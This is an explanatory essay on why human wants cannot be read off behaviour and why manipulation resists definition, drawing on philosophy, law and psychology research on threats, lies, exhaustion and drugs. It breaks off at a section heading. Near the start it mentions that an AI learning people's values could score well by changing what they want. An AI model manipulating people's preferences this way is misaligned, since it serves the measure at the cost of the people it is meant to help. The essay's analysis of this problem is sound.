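# Why humans are not clearly defined agents, and why this makes manipulation hard to define and exclude

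## What it means to treat a person as an agent

Manipulation is influence over a person that is illegitimate in some way. Influence is any effect, good or bad, on someone's beliefs, wants or choices. A teacher and a swindler both influence people, but only the swindler manipulates them. People agree on many such examples but disagree about what makes the influence illegitimate. Most explanations refer to what the victim wanted or how well the victim was reasoning. Philosophers and judges argued over these explanations long before engineers took an interest. Engineers now want to build AI systems that find out what people want and help them get it, and a system could score well at that job by changing what people want.

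When we talk about what someone wanted and how well they reasoned, we treat them as an agent, meaning a system whose behaviour we can usefully describe as pursuing aims on the basis of beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how this works in *True Believers* (1981). We first decide to treat the thing as rational, then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

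The word "usefully" matters, because almost anything fits the rest of the definition. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could predict that without giving it desires or beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proved a general version of this point, that every system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, if only in a trivial way. Usually, more than one such interpretation fits the same system.

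### Policies, rewards and planners

Economists and computer scientists have a compact way of writing this down. A policy is a full description of what someone does in every situation, including situations where somebody is threatening or drugging them. Formally it is a function π that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. A reward function r scores outcomes or actions, and represents what the person wants. A planner is the process, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. The perfectly rational planner picks the policy with the highest expected value of

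r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A flawed planner might ignore everything after Thursday, or choose badly after midnight. When a planner and a reward function together reproduce the policy, the pair is a decomposition of it.

An observer sees a person's behaviour, which shows only parts of the policy, and reconstructs the planner and the reward function. In value learning, an AI attempts this reconstruction, inferring what people want from their behaviour or other evidence instead of being told. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function on which the observed behaviour would score well. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well on it.

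This works well enough to be in commercial use. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the method assumes that travellers choose rationally, and even if they do, several reward functions can fit the same trips. A function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that getting the reward right depends on modelling the human correctly. The rationality assumption is probably close to true for drivers going home from work, few of whom choose their route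 under threat.

### Mara's signature

Mara owns a third of a small bakery, and a buyer wants her share. Yesterday she would have refused the contract. Today she signs it. There are four versions of what happened in between:

- The buyer threatens to hurt her brother if she refuses.
- The buyer tells her that she can cancel within a year, which is false.
- The buyer keeps her up all night, returning to the same request.
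- The buyer puts a drug in her drink that makes her calm and trusting.

Most obviously, the threat changed her options, the lie changed her beliefs, the sleepless night changed her reasoning and the drug changed her wants. The problem is that each version can also be described in any of the other three ways.

| | Her options changed | Her beliefs changed | Her reasoning changed | Her wants changed |
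|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Refusing now brings harm to her brother | She now thinks the buyer is violent | Fear keeps her from thinking of the police | Her brother's safety now matters more to her than the bakery |
| Lie | The deal she means to accept is not on offer | She thinks she can cancel | She trusts a promise she would normally check | The promise got her to like the idea of selling, and she would now sell without it |
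| Sleepless night | Signing is the quickest way to bed | Her objections have slipped her mind | She cannot follow the consequences through | She wants rest more than the bakery |
| Drug | Signing brings a calm that refusing does not | She takes the buyer for a friend | She no longer weighs risks | She has stopped caring about the bakery |

Some of these entries are strained. For example, hardly anyone would say the threat changed how much Mara loves her brother. But the signature does not rule out the strained entries, and most rows contain at least two entries that a sensible person might defend.

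Suppose that signing a contract is worth -10 points to Mara and refusing is worth 0, so a sound planner refuses. Mara refused yesterday, when she was rested, but signs today after a sleepless night. One account is that her planner picks the worse option when she is exhausted. Another is that her planner is always sound, and that when she is exhausted she gets 15 points for going to bed at once, which signing lets her do. Signing then scores 5 and refusing still scores 0. Both accounts fit her behaviour on both days. But on the first, a friend who tears up the contract helps her, while on the second the friend takes away something she knowingly chose. Watching her for longer would narrow the possibilities in practice, though no amount of behaviour can separate her planner from her reward without some further assumption.

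A case much like Mara's reached a California appeal court in 1966. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, the schoolteacher Donald Odorizzi wanted to take back his resignation. By his account, the police had arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, and he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said that the district would fire him and publicise the affair unless he resigned at once, in which case he could still find work elsewhere. He signed. The criminal charges were later dismissed, but the district would not take him back.

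The court's reasoning follows the columns of the table. It found no duress, because the officials had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings and announcing a lawful step is not an unlawful threat. It found no fraud, because Odorizzi had not alleged that they knew their assurances were false. It did let the claim of undue influence go forward, defining undue influence as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". That definition assumes that one can tell a person's will from their judgement, and the judges had no way to do so. Instead, they listed circumstances that make persuasion excessive when several occur together: an odd hour or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, no adviser present. This is a reasonable way for a court to decide cases, but it leaves open what the circumstances are evidence of.

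### Four pairs

Each thing the buyer does to Mara has a close relative that most people accept.

An honest warning can have the same effect as a threat. Suppose a neighbour tells Mara that her brother's creditors will hurt him unless she raises money by Friday. She feels the same fear, faces the same two options and signs the same contract as she would under a threat. The neighbour will not be the one who hurts him, but that difference does not settle every case. Odorizzi's superintendent announced something that he would carry out himself and was also obliged to carry out. Philosophers often put threats in a separate category. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control someone's actions, and distinguishes it from manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes, among tactics that could reasonably be called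 manipulation, letting a friend know that one will sulk or withdraw the friendship if she chooses wrongly, which is a threat by most standards. The threat is included here because it raises the same difficulty as the other three cases.

Lying is similar to simplifying. A notary who summarizes a forty-page contract in three sentences for a client, Mara, knowingly leaves her with a few false beliefs about it. But Mara would be worse off if the notary gave her the forty pages instead of the summary.

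The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists continual nagging as a form of manipulation, but wearing someone down resembles a long, frank discussion. Suppose Mara's sister sits up with her until two in the morning going through the bakery's accounts, and Mara changes her mind. Most people would call this a good conversation, even though Mara's tiredness may well have played a part.

Finally, a drug that someone didn't ask for could be the same molecule, at the same dose, as a prescribed medicine. If Mara takes something for anxiety and then finds that she can face selling, that change may be exactly what she went to the doctor for.

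Anyone who proposes a definition of manipulation has to account for these pairs. It is easy to write a definition that covers all four of the buyer's methods, but rather hard to keep it from also covering the actions of the neighbour, the notary, the sister and the doctor.

### The thermostat

The ambiguity about what Mara wants might remain however much we learned about her brain. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, has an argument for this that starts with a thermostat.

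A simple thermostat has one temperature sensor, one dial and one wire to the furnace. In an ordinary house, one can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the house to be as warm as the dial setting. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about them and behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Neither description is the thermostat's true desire. One can write a more accurate model that covers both houses, and another that also covers a house with a candle under the sensor, but each more accurate model relies less on wants. The process ends in a description of voltages that doesn't mention wants at all.

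Steiner thinks people are like this. In the surroundings where humans evolved, "wants fresh fruit and vegetables" is a good model of a person. When crisps are available, the person eats crisps, so the model has to become "wants things that taste good". After an injection of heroin, the person will seek more heroin, and chemistry is the best way to predict that. The fruit model failed because it only ever worked in a certain range of surroundings, not because the person had secretly wanted crisps all along. Similarly, a model of Mara as someone who wants to keep her bakery works at the breakfast table, but after the drug a pharmacologist may predict her behaviour better than her sister can. On Steiner's view, no level of description is the correct one for finding her true wants, so telling an AI to assume that she is an agent and infer her values does not give it a definite task.

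The reply is that we need wants and beliefs to predict people, but not to predict thermostats. *Agents and Devices* (2018), borrowing Dennett's examples, makes this point by comparing the lengths of descriptions. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "it wants the room at the setting", so a thermostat is a borderline case. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. The difference is presumably even larger for people.

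In Dennett's own version, a Martian can predict the movement of every particle on Earth by physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, hears that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating each turn and near-collision on the road, but misses that the car would have come by another road if the first had been closed. That pattern is real whether or not anyone looks for it. Dennett adds that fewer rival interpretations fit a system as it becomes more complex. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could equally well regulate a water tank, but if it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would be hard to interpret as being about anything except heating. Dennett considers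 it a practically negligible worry that radically different interpretations of a human being could be equally well supported.

This seems right as an answer to the claim that people do not really want anything, but it helps less in Mara's case. Dennett makes an exception for fatigue, malfunction and self-deception. In those conditions the method stops giving clear results, and on his account there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants. Two of the buyer's four methods work by putting Mara in such a condition.

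A test from DeepMind researchers divides the four cases in the same way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test. People usually pass if someone tells them about the change, although the paper notes that humans can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts. If Mara learns that the threat is empty, or that the contract has no cancellation clause, she won't sign. After the sleepless night or the drug, she might hear this and still sign. The threat and the lie leave her agency intact and rely on it, so manipulation cannot simply be the loss of agency.

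In *The AI is the model*, Steiner accepts that an AI should be able to look at a collection of atoms and see a man who wants to go to the gym. But Steiner argues that this requires choosing how abstractly to describe the man, the gym and the going, and that the atoms don't determine that choice. Both sides use people's wants to predict what they will do, but they disagree about whether successful prediction in ordinary circumstances identifies a single set of wants that still holds after someone has changed the person or their surroundings.

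Somebody can always change the person. The textbook picture separates an agent from its environment, with information passing in and actions passing out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts from the fact that a real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, and Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* applies this to people. An AI that reads its operator's wishes from a keyboard will also read whatever the cat types, and Wentworth argues that any other channel would also leave out part of the person or let in something else. Mara's signature is a channel of this kind. Ignoring what people do in an altered state doesn't solve the problem, because some people drink to lose their inhibitions, so the sober person chose the drunk one's behaviour. Hunger, age and the company people keep also change what they want. Mara had always been under some influence, so we can't measure what the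 buyer did against an uninfluenced version of her.

People respond to this problem in different ways. Some argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to show what a person wants. A related view is that nobody can tell manipulation from help without a model of the particular person. Others would define manipulation by its means, such as deception or pressure that bypasses someone's reasoning, whatever that person wanted. Some would let the person being influenced decide whether it was manipulation. Others would instead change the influencer, by building AI that has no stake in what people come to want. And some doubt that an exact definition exists, and would rely on judgement.

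## How threats, lies, tiredness and drugs change what people choose

Nobody can say what Mara would have done if the buyer had let her sleep, because nobody can observe her making the same choice both tired and rested. Experimenters therefore compare groups. They keep half their volunteers awake, let the other half sleep, and ask everyone to sign the same document. The difference in how many sign is the effect of the sleepless night. If the experimenters ask more questions later, they can also learn whether the volunteers' beliefs or wants changed along with the choice, and whether the change lasted.

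### Threats and false evidence

Researchers can't seriously threaten their volunteers, so most of what we know about serious threats comes from court records. During the Salem witch trials of 1692, 55 people confessed to witchcraft, and the colony executed people who refused to, so even innocent people had a good reason to confess. Psychologists call it a compliant false confession when someone who knows they are innocent confesses to escape something worse. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews several hundred years of such cases. In one from 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. They retracted their confessions immediately, but the court convicted them anyway, and they were exonerated 13 years later. The pressure changed what they chose to say, but they still believed they were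 innocent, and nothing suggests that it changed what they wanted.

A lie about the evidence can also make innocent people more likely to confess. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a computer task and warned them not to press a certain key. The experimenter then accused each student of crashing the computer by pressing it. All were innocent and at first denied it, but 48 per cent signed a confession when asked. In other sessions, a woman secretly working with the experimenter said she had seen the student hit the key, and 94 per cent signed. Some of those who signed came to believe they had done it, and some made up details of how it happened.

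People can easily believe they hit a wrong key, so this experiment may exaggerate how readily they accept guilt. *The prevalence of false confessions in experimental laboratory simulations* (Woody, Stewart and Pulos, 2018) pooled experiments of this type and found fewer false confessions when the forbidden key was somewhere a finger was unlikely to land, or when the accusation was of cheating. But false evidence still raised the rate. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent analysis, covers 29 experiments and estimates that false or exaggerated evidence roughly triples the odds of a false confession compared with simply asking. If 20 per cent of innocent people would confess when simply asked, about 43 per cent would confess when faced with such evidence. The true effect may be smaller,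 because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The same analysis found that these tactics produce fewer true confessions than interviews that aim to gather information, so a confession that follows them is also weaker evidence of guilt.

People who come to believe their own false confessions often seem to reason quite well from what they have been told. In 1973, police told 18-year-old Peter Reilly, whose mother had just died violently, that he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. Reilly had no memory of attacking her, but if the test was infallible, his memory had to be wrong. His reasoning needed only one false premise, the claim about the test, and after some hours he concluded, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described slashing her throat, which he had not done.

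True beliefs can also lead innocent people to confess. In some interrogations, the police pretend to have evidence that a laboratory has yet to test, but don't claim that it points to the suspect. Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which this bluff made innocent people more likely to confess, because they expected the evidence to clear them later.

The false belief can last for decades, though some researchers think that it usually fades soon after the interrogation. In Iceland in the 1970s, six suspects confessed to two supposed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five of them came to distrust their memories so deeply that their belief in their own guilt lasted between a month and several years. In Nebraska, four people confessed to a murder after a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed the memory of it. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years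 later, and two of them still had vivid memories of the killing. These are the extreme cases that reached the courts and the literature, so they don't show how often a planted belief lasts this long.

### Lies about what a person said

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden lie to people about what they chose, much as police officers lie to suspects about what they did. In their first experiment, from 2005, the researchers showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps. After the other swaps, they mostly gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down a few seconds before. The researchers called this choice blindness.

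People also often fail to notice when their stated opinions are altered. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reversed two of each person's answers on a paper survey of moral questions, and 69 per cent of people missed at least one reversal. Many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) altered voters' answers during a Swedish election campaign, on the issues that divided the two main coalitions. The voters detected at most 22 per cent of the changes.

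None of this shows that anybody's opinion changed, since a person might defend an answer for two minutes and then forget about it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested for lasting change in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people at the university mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then discussed four of the answers with each person, after the tablet had moved two of them to the other side of the midpoint. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, 73 per cent of their ratings for the accepted statements were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers, and a week later 41 per cent still were. Among answers that the tablet had left alone, 12 per cent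 had crossed the midpoint a week later. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

The 41 per cent figure is a little misleading because people mostly accepted changes to opinions that they had held with less confidence. Those opinions tended to lie nearer the midpoint of the scale, so a small shift was enough to cross it. It is fairer to compare all the answers that the tablet altered, whether or not people accepted the change, with those it left alone. By that measure, the false feedback did change people's stated opinions, but only modestly, by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week.

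People who said nothing about a switch may have missed it, or they may have been too polite to mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people in Germany. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which eight times showed each of them the wrong photograph as the one they had chosen. They pointed out 56 per cent of these switches as they happened. Afterwards the experimenters explained the trick, showed them all the pairs on a sheet and asked which had been switched. They picked out 84 per cent, with very few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at switches they never mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for them.

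People notice eight switches more easily than two, and a photograph on a screen lacks the authority of one that a person hands them. But some people who seem not to notice a switch are going along with the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people object more often when the experimenter seems unreliable. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people were less confident in switched answers than in their own, even when they hadn't reported anything wrong. It also found no change in how people meant to vote, although the Swedish researchers had found one.

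Politeness doesn't easily explain the answers that people gave on paper a week later, however. A better explanation, suggested by the 2018 experiments, is that people who give reasons for an opinion partly persuade themselves of it. The experimenter asked half of the participants to explain each answer and the other half only to read it out. Among those who accepted a switched answer, the ones who had explained it moved about 10 points further. (Over all the switched answers in the first experiment, including those that people corrected, the difference was small enough to be chance.) On this explanation, the lie first changes what people believe they said, and their own arguments then change their opinion, without anyone else having to argue for the new position.

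### Exhaustion

American police interrogations usually last between half an hour and two hours. Those that led to proven false confessions lasted 16 hours on average, among cases where the length was recorded. An interrogation that long usually runs into the night, but it also involves isolation, fear and repeated accusation, so we can't use court records to separate the effect of lost sleep from that of these other pressures.

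*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a night without sleep makes people more likely to confess to something they didn't do. The researchers had 88 students at Michigan State University do computer tasks over several sessions and warned them repeatedly never to press the Escape key, saying it would destroy data. One evening 44 of the students went to bed in the laboratory and the rest stayed up all night under supervision. In the morning each student was asked to read and sign a summary of their time in the study, which falsely said they had pressed Escape in the first session a week earlier. It was signed by 18 per cent of the rested students and 50 per cent of the sleepless ones. After those who refused had read the statement again and been asked a second time, the totals rose to 39 and 68 per cent.

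With so few people, the estimate is very uncertain. Sleeplessness might have multiplied the odds of signing at the first request by anything from 1.7 to nearly 12. Everyone who came on a given night got the same treatment, so the students were not randomized individually, but they did not know which kind of night they had picked until about eleven in the evening. Nobody told them what would happen if they signed, whereas a suspect usually knows that a confession is serious. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary, which seems right. Far more research supports the broader finding that lost sleep harms attention, memory and judgement.

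Krizan and Curran give two accounts of why a tired suspect would confess, the same two we had for Mara. The suspect may want rest so badly that confessing is worth it, or may be unable to think through what a confession will lead to. One result from Michigan supports the second account. In the first session, the students had answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Losing sleep had a larger effect on whether students signed among those who had given the tempting answers. That suggests a failure to stop and check, though students who dislike effort might both rush the puzzles and sign whatever gets them home soonest. The experiment measured whether students signed, and the change in their capacity to think is inferred from that. It did not follow anyone beyond that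 morning. The students presumably recovered after a night's sleep, but a suspect who recovers has still signed a confession.

The theory of ego depletion, a popular account of exhaustion, has fared much worse. It says that self-control draws on a limited supply, which any effort of will reduces. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) describes it as a prominent explanation of why suspects confess. In the usual experiment, people spend a few minutes on tedious work that requires self-restraint, and then their self-control is tested on a different task. Hundreds of small studies reported that the first task weakened self-control on the second. Then Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) ran one version in 23 laboratories with over 2,000 people and found almost no effect. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), who included some of the theory's supporters,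 tested it in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people and also found an effect close to zero.

These failures are evidence against the idea that Mara has a store of willpower which the buyer empties by repeating a question. They don't undermine the Michigan result, because a few minutes of dull work are very different from a night without sleep. If repeated asking works on someone who is wide awake, it may be because she wants it to stop, which would make it more like a mild threat than a drug.

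### Drugs

The best evidence that a chemical can change what people want comes from a side effect of dopamine agonists, which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease. These drugs imitate dopamine, a brain chemical that Parkinson's patients lack, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, looked for these compulsions in 470 patients in Luxembourg and found them in 15.4 per cent of those taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. They followed 156 patients for two years, and the compulsions became more common among those taking an agonist.

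Published estimates of how many Parkinson's patients have such problems range from 3.5 to 58.3 per cent, according to *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, partly because some studies count only a few serious disorders and others also count absorbing hobbies. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one compulsive behaviour, but only 4.2 per cent reported pathological gambling.

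Doctors choose who gets the drug, so these comparisons are weaker than an experiment. Perhaps the disease itself causes the gambling, and the patients on agonists have a different form of the disease. One way to check is to look at people without Parkinson's who take the same drugs for a prolactinoma, a usually benign tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports a study in which 8 per cent of the treated patients showed signs of hypersexuality on a questionnaire and none of the comparison group did. On other questionnaires, 61 per cent of the same patients scored positive for some impulse control disorder, so these questionnaires probably count a good deal of ordinary behaviour as disordered. Even so, Parkinson's disease cannot be the whole explanation.

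The compulsions often fade when people take less of the drug or stop taking it. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* says that lowering the dose usually helps. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were more common among people taking an agonist than among people who had stopped. Compulsive behaviour is itself a reason to stop, so the people who had stopped probably included many of the worst cases, which makes their lower rates stronger evidence that stopping helps.

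It is unclear whether these patients came to want to gamble or lost the ability to resist. Doctors assume the second when they define an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an urge to do something pleasurable but harmful. That definition places the fault in the planner and assumes that the patient's wants stayed the same. But a patient who gambles for two years, plans each trip to the casino carefully and hides it from the family seems to be pursuing an aim. Most people are persuaded otherwise because the gambling started when the patients took the tablets and stopped when they came off them, and because patients are often horrified afterwards. However, using that horror to decide what a patient really wanted assumes that the later person has the authority to judge the earlier one.

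Psychedelic drugs make this harder, because some reported changes last for months after the drug wears off, and people are often glad of them. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) gave high doses of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. Those who had what the researchers classed as a mystical experience scored higher afterwards on openness, a personality trait that covers imagination, curiosity and an interest in art and ideas. Their scores were still above their starting point more than a year later. This attracted a lot of attention because adults' personality scores usually change slowly. But the participants had volunteered for an unusual spiritual experience, and researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical one.

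Newer evidence suggests that psilocybin may not be unusual in changing personality. Weiss and colleagues (2023) compared personality scores in a randomised trial that gave 59 people with depression either psilocybin or escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant. Both groups also received psychological support. After six weeks, openness had risen in both groups, with no clear difference between the drugs on any trait. At six months, the rise in openness was no longer clear in either group, though both were still less prone to negative emotions than at the start. The trial was small and its participants were ill, and recovery from depression changes how people answer personality questions. It seems that some people's outlook changes for a long time after they take psychedelics, and that nobody has yet shown how much of this change the drug itself causes.

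### Anchors, prices and moods

Much weaker influences also move people's choices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed business students ordinary goods, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each item, and then said the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16, even though everyone knew the number was meaningless.

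Later researchers have had trouble getting effects of this size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with common goods and found only very weak effects, with none for gambles. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect on average. In the original study, the students' offers were arbitrary in level but sensible in relation to each other, so nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Anyone who saw only one student's offers would have thought the student knew exactly what each item was worth to them.

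The way an experimenter asks can change which of two bets people prefer, even without an anchor, lies, pressure or tiredness. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people two bets of similar average value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each bet, put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 people, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The economists Grether and Plott suspected that Lichtenstein and Slovic had been careless, so they ran their own version, published in 1979, with real money and controls for every explanation they could think of, and still found the reversals.

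Small influences can also change people's moods, although perhaps less than people feared. Sunstein's *Manipulation* begins with an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users in 2012. For a week, it showed some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. The result caused widespread alarm, and Sunstein writes that Facebook did have power over its users' emotions. But the effect was very small. By the company's own figures, cutting positive posts reduced the share of positive words that people wrote by about a tenth of a percentage point. Facebook also counted words and did not measure feelings, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep good news to themselves without feeling any worse. The published result covers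 only that week, so it doesn't show whether any effect lasted.

### Settled or constructed preferences

Some researchers interpret this evidence to mean that people have settled preferences, which these influences distort or stop them from expressing. Others think people work out many of their preferences when asked, from whatever is at hand, including the wording of the question, the last number they saw and what they think they said before.

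One argument that people have settled preferences is that their views are stable when nobody interferes. In the Swedish experiments, people who received no false feedback and rated a political statement twice within minutes changed their rating by about one point out of a hundred on average, and by about two after a week. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a study in which people's party loyalties hardly changed over almost four decades. When political scientists showed that a ten-minute conversation on the doorstep could change people's attitudes towards transgender people, their colleagues treated it as a sensation, which they wouldn't have done if such changes were common. The influences also fail most often where one would expect a settled preference to resist them. People were most likely to correct a switched answer when their opinion was both strong and confident, and much of the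 shift in opinion wore off within a week. The Parkinson's patients also fit this view if they stop gambling when they stop taking the drug.

Stable answers don't prove that the preference existed before the question, because someone who builds an answer from the same materials every time will give the same answer every time. Preference reversals are the most serious problem for the view that preferences are already settled. Choosing between bets and pricing them each produce a fairly consistent ranking, but the two rankings contradict each other. If the person has a true ranking, we can't tell from the experiment whether the choices or the prices express it. The bids that students made for keyboards and wine are almost as serious a problem. They were orderly, which economists usually take as a sign of real preferences, but their size depended at least partly on the students' Social Security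 numbers.

The constructed view can go too far, because preferences probably differ in how settled they are. Nobody has made a parent stop caring about a child by switching an answer on a survey, and the largest effects tend to come from experiments on things people have had little reason to think about, such as the price of a keyboard or which of two strangers has the nicer face. Mara's concern for her brother is very likely settled, but the amount she would accept for a third of a bakery probably isn't, unless she has tried to sell it before.

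If Mara had a settled price before the negotiation, we can at least describe a dishonest buyer's manipulation as getting her to accept less than that price. But if she had no price until the negotiation began, the buyer's opening offer helped to create it, as an honest buyer's offer, her sister's opinion or an accountant's valuation would have. The buyer then had no original price to distort. We could still object to the lie or the sleepless night, but we would need a reason other than the gap between what she wanted and what she got.

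## The view that behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

Suppose Mara did have a settled price for her share of the bakery, and an observer wants to know whether the buyer got her to accept less. The observer could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and the buyer may have influenced it too. The observer therefore has to infer what Mara wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone never shows what a person wants, even to an observer who prefers simple explanations.

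They make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows Mara's entire policy, including what she would do under threat, drugged or half asleep, and how the world responds to each of her actions. Watching her for longer would add nothing, so the observer only has to find the right way to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

An observer who only wanted to predict Mara could skip this step, because the policy already contains every prediction. But someone who wants to help her has to know which of her actions serve her wants and which are mistakes. Economists have a similar problem. According to Rawat and Rust, they can't use a model that merely summarises people's choices to work out whether a new tax would leave those people better off. Instead, they infer people's preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. One team used this method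 to conclude that most Danes would gain if their government cut the tax on new cars and raised the tax on petrol. That conclusion depends on the assumption that Danes make rational choices about cars.

### Any wants fit any behaviour

As before, π is the policy and r the reward function. Write p for the planner, so that the pair (p, r) is a decomposition of π when p(r) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function r, there is a planner p with p(r) = π. The proof takes two lines:

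Let p be the planner that gives back π for every reward function.
Then, in particular, p(r) = π.

Someone with such a planner would behave the same way whatever she wanted. Mara's behaviour doesn't rule this out, though it is hard to believe that she would refuse when rested and sign when exhausted even if she had always hated the bakery. The observer sees only the behaviour her planner produces from the wants she has, and so can't check what it would produce from different ones.

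The same gap appears if we try to use probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains Mara's behaviour, we would need to know how likely that behaviour is if the reward function is hers:

P(π | r) = Σₚ P(π | r, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability of each planner before anyone observed Mara. Evaluating the formula requires P(p), which no observation of Mara can provide. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an example of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

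### Five accounts of one signature

Three decompositions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit any policy. In the first, Mara reasons perfectly and wants to do exactly what she does. In the second, she always does the opposite of what she wants. In the third, she has no wants and acts from fixed habit. The table compares them with the ordinary account, in which signing is bad for Mara and exhaustion impairs her reasoning, and with the reverse of that account.

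| Account | Scores when rested | Scores when exhausted | How her planner chooses | What the sleepless night cost her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Refuse 1, sign 0 | Refuse 0, sign 1 | Takes the higher score | Nothing |
| Contrary planner | Refuse -1, sign 0 | Refuse 0, sign -1 | Takes the lower score | Nothing extra, since she does the worst thing on both days |
| Habit | Refuse 0, sign 0 | Refuse 0, sign 0 | Refuses when rested and signs when exhausted, whatever the scores | Nothing, since she wants nothing |
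| Ordinary account | Refuse 0, sign -10 | Refuse 0, sign -10 | Takes the higher score when rested and the lower when exhausted | 10 points |
| Ordinary account reversed | Refuse 0, sign 10 | Refuse 0, sign 10 | Takes the lower score when rested and the higher when exhausted | It gained her 10 points |

All five accounts predict that Mara refuses when rested and signs when exhausted, but they differ widely on what a friend should do. If Mara is a perfect planner, the buyer gave her a new want and then let her satisfy it, and the friend should leave the contract alone. If she is a contrary planner, the friend should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do. If she acts from habit, nobody can help or harm her.

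Nobody would seriously propose any of these three. The reversed account is harder to dismiss, because people sometimes talk about each other this way. On this account, Mara has wanted to sell for years, her daytime caution always stopped her, and exhaustion finally let her do it, so the buyer did her a favour.

### What a wrong guess could cost

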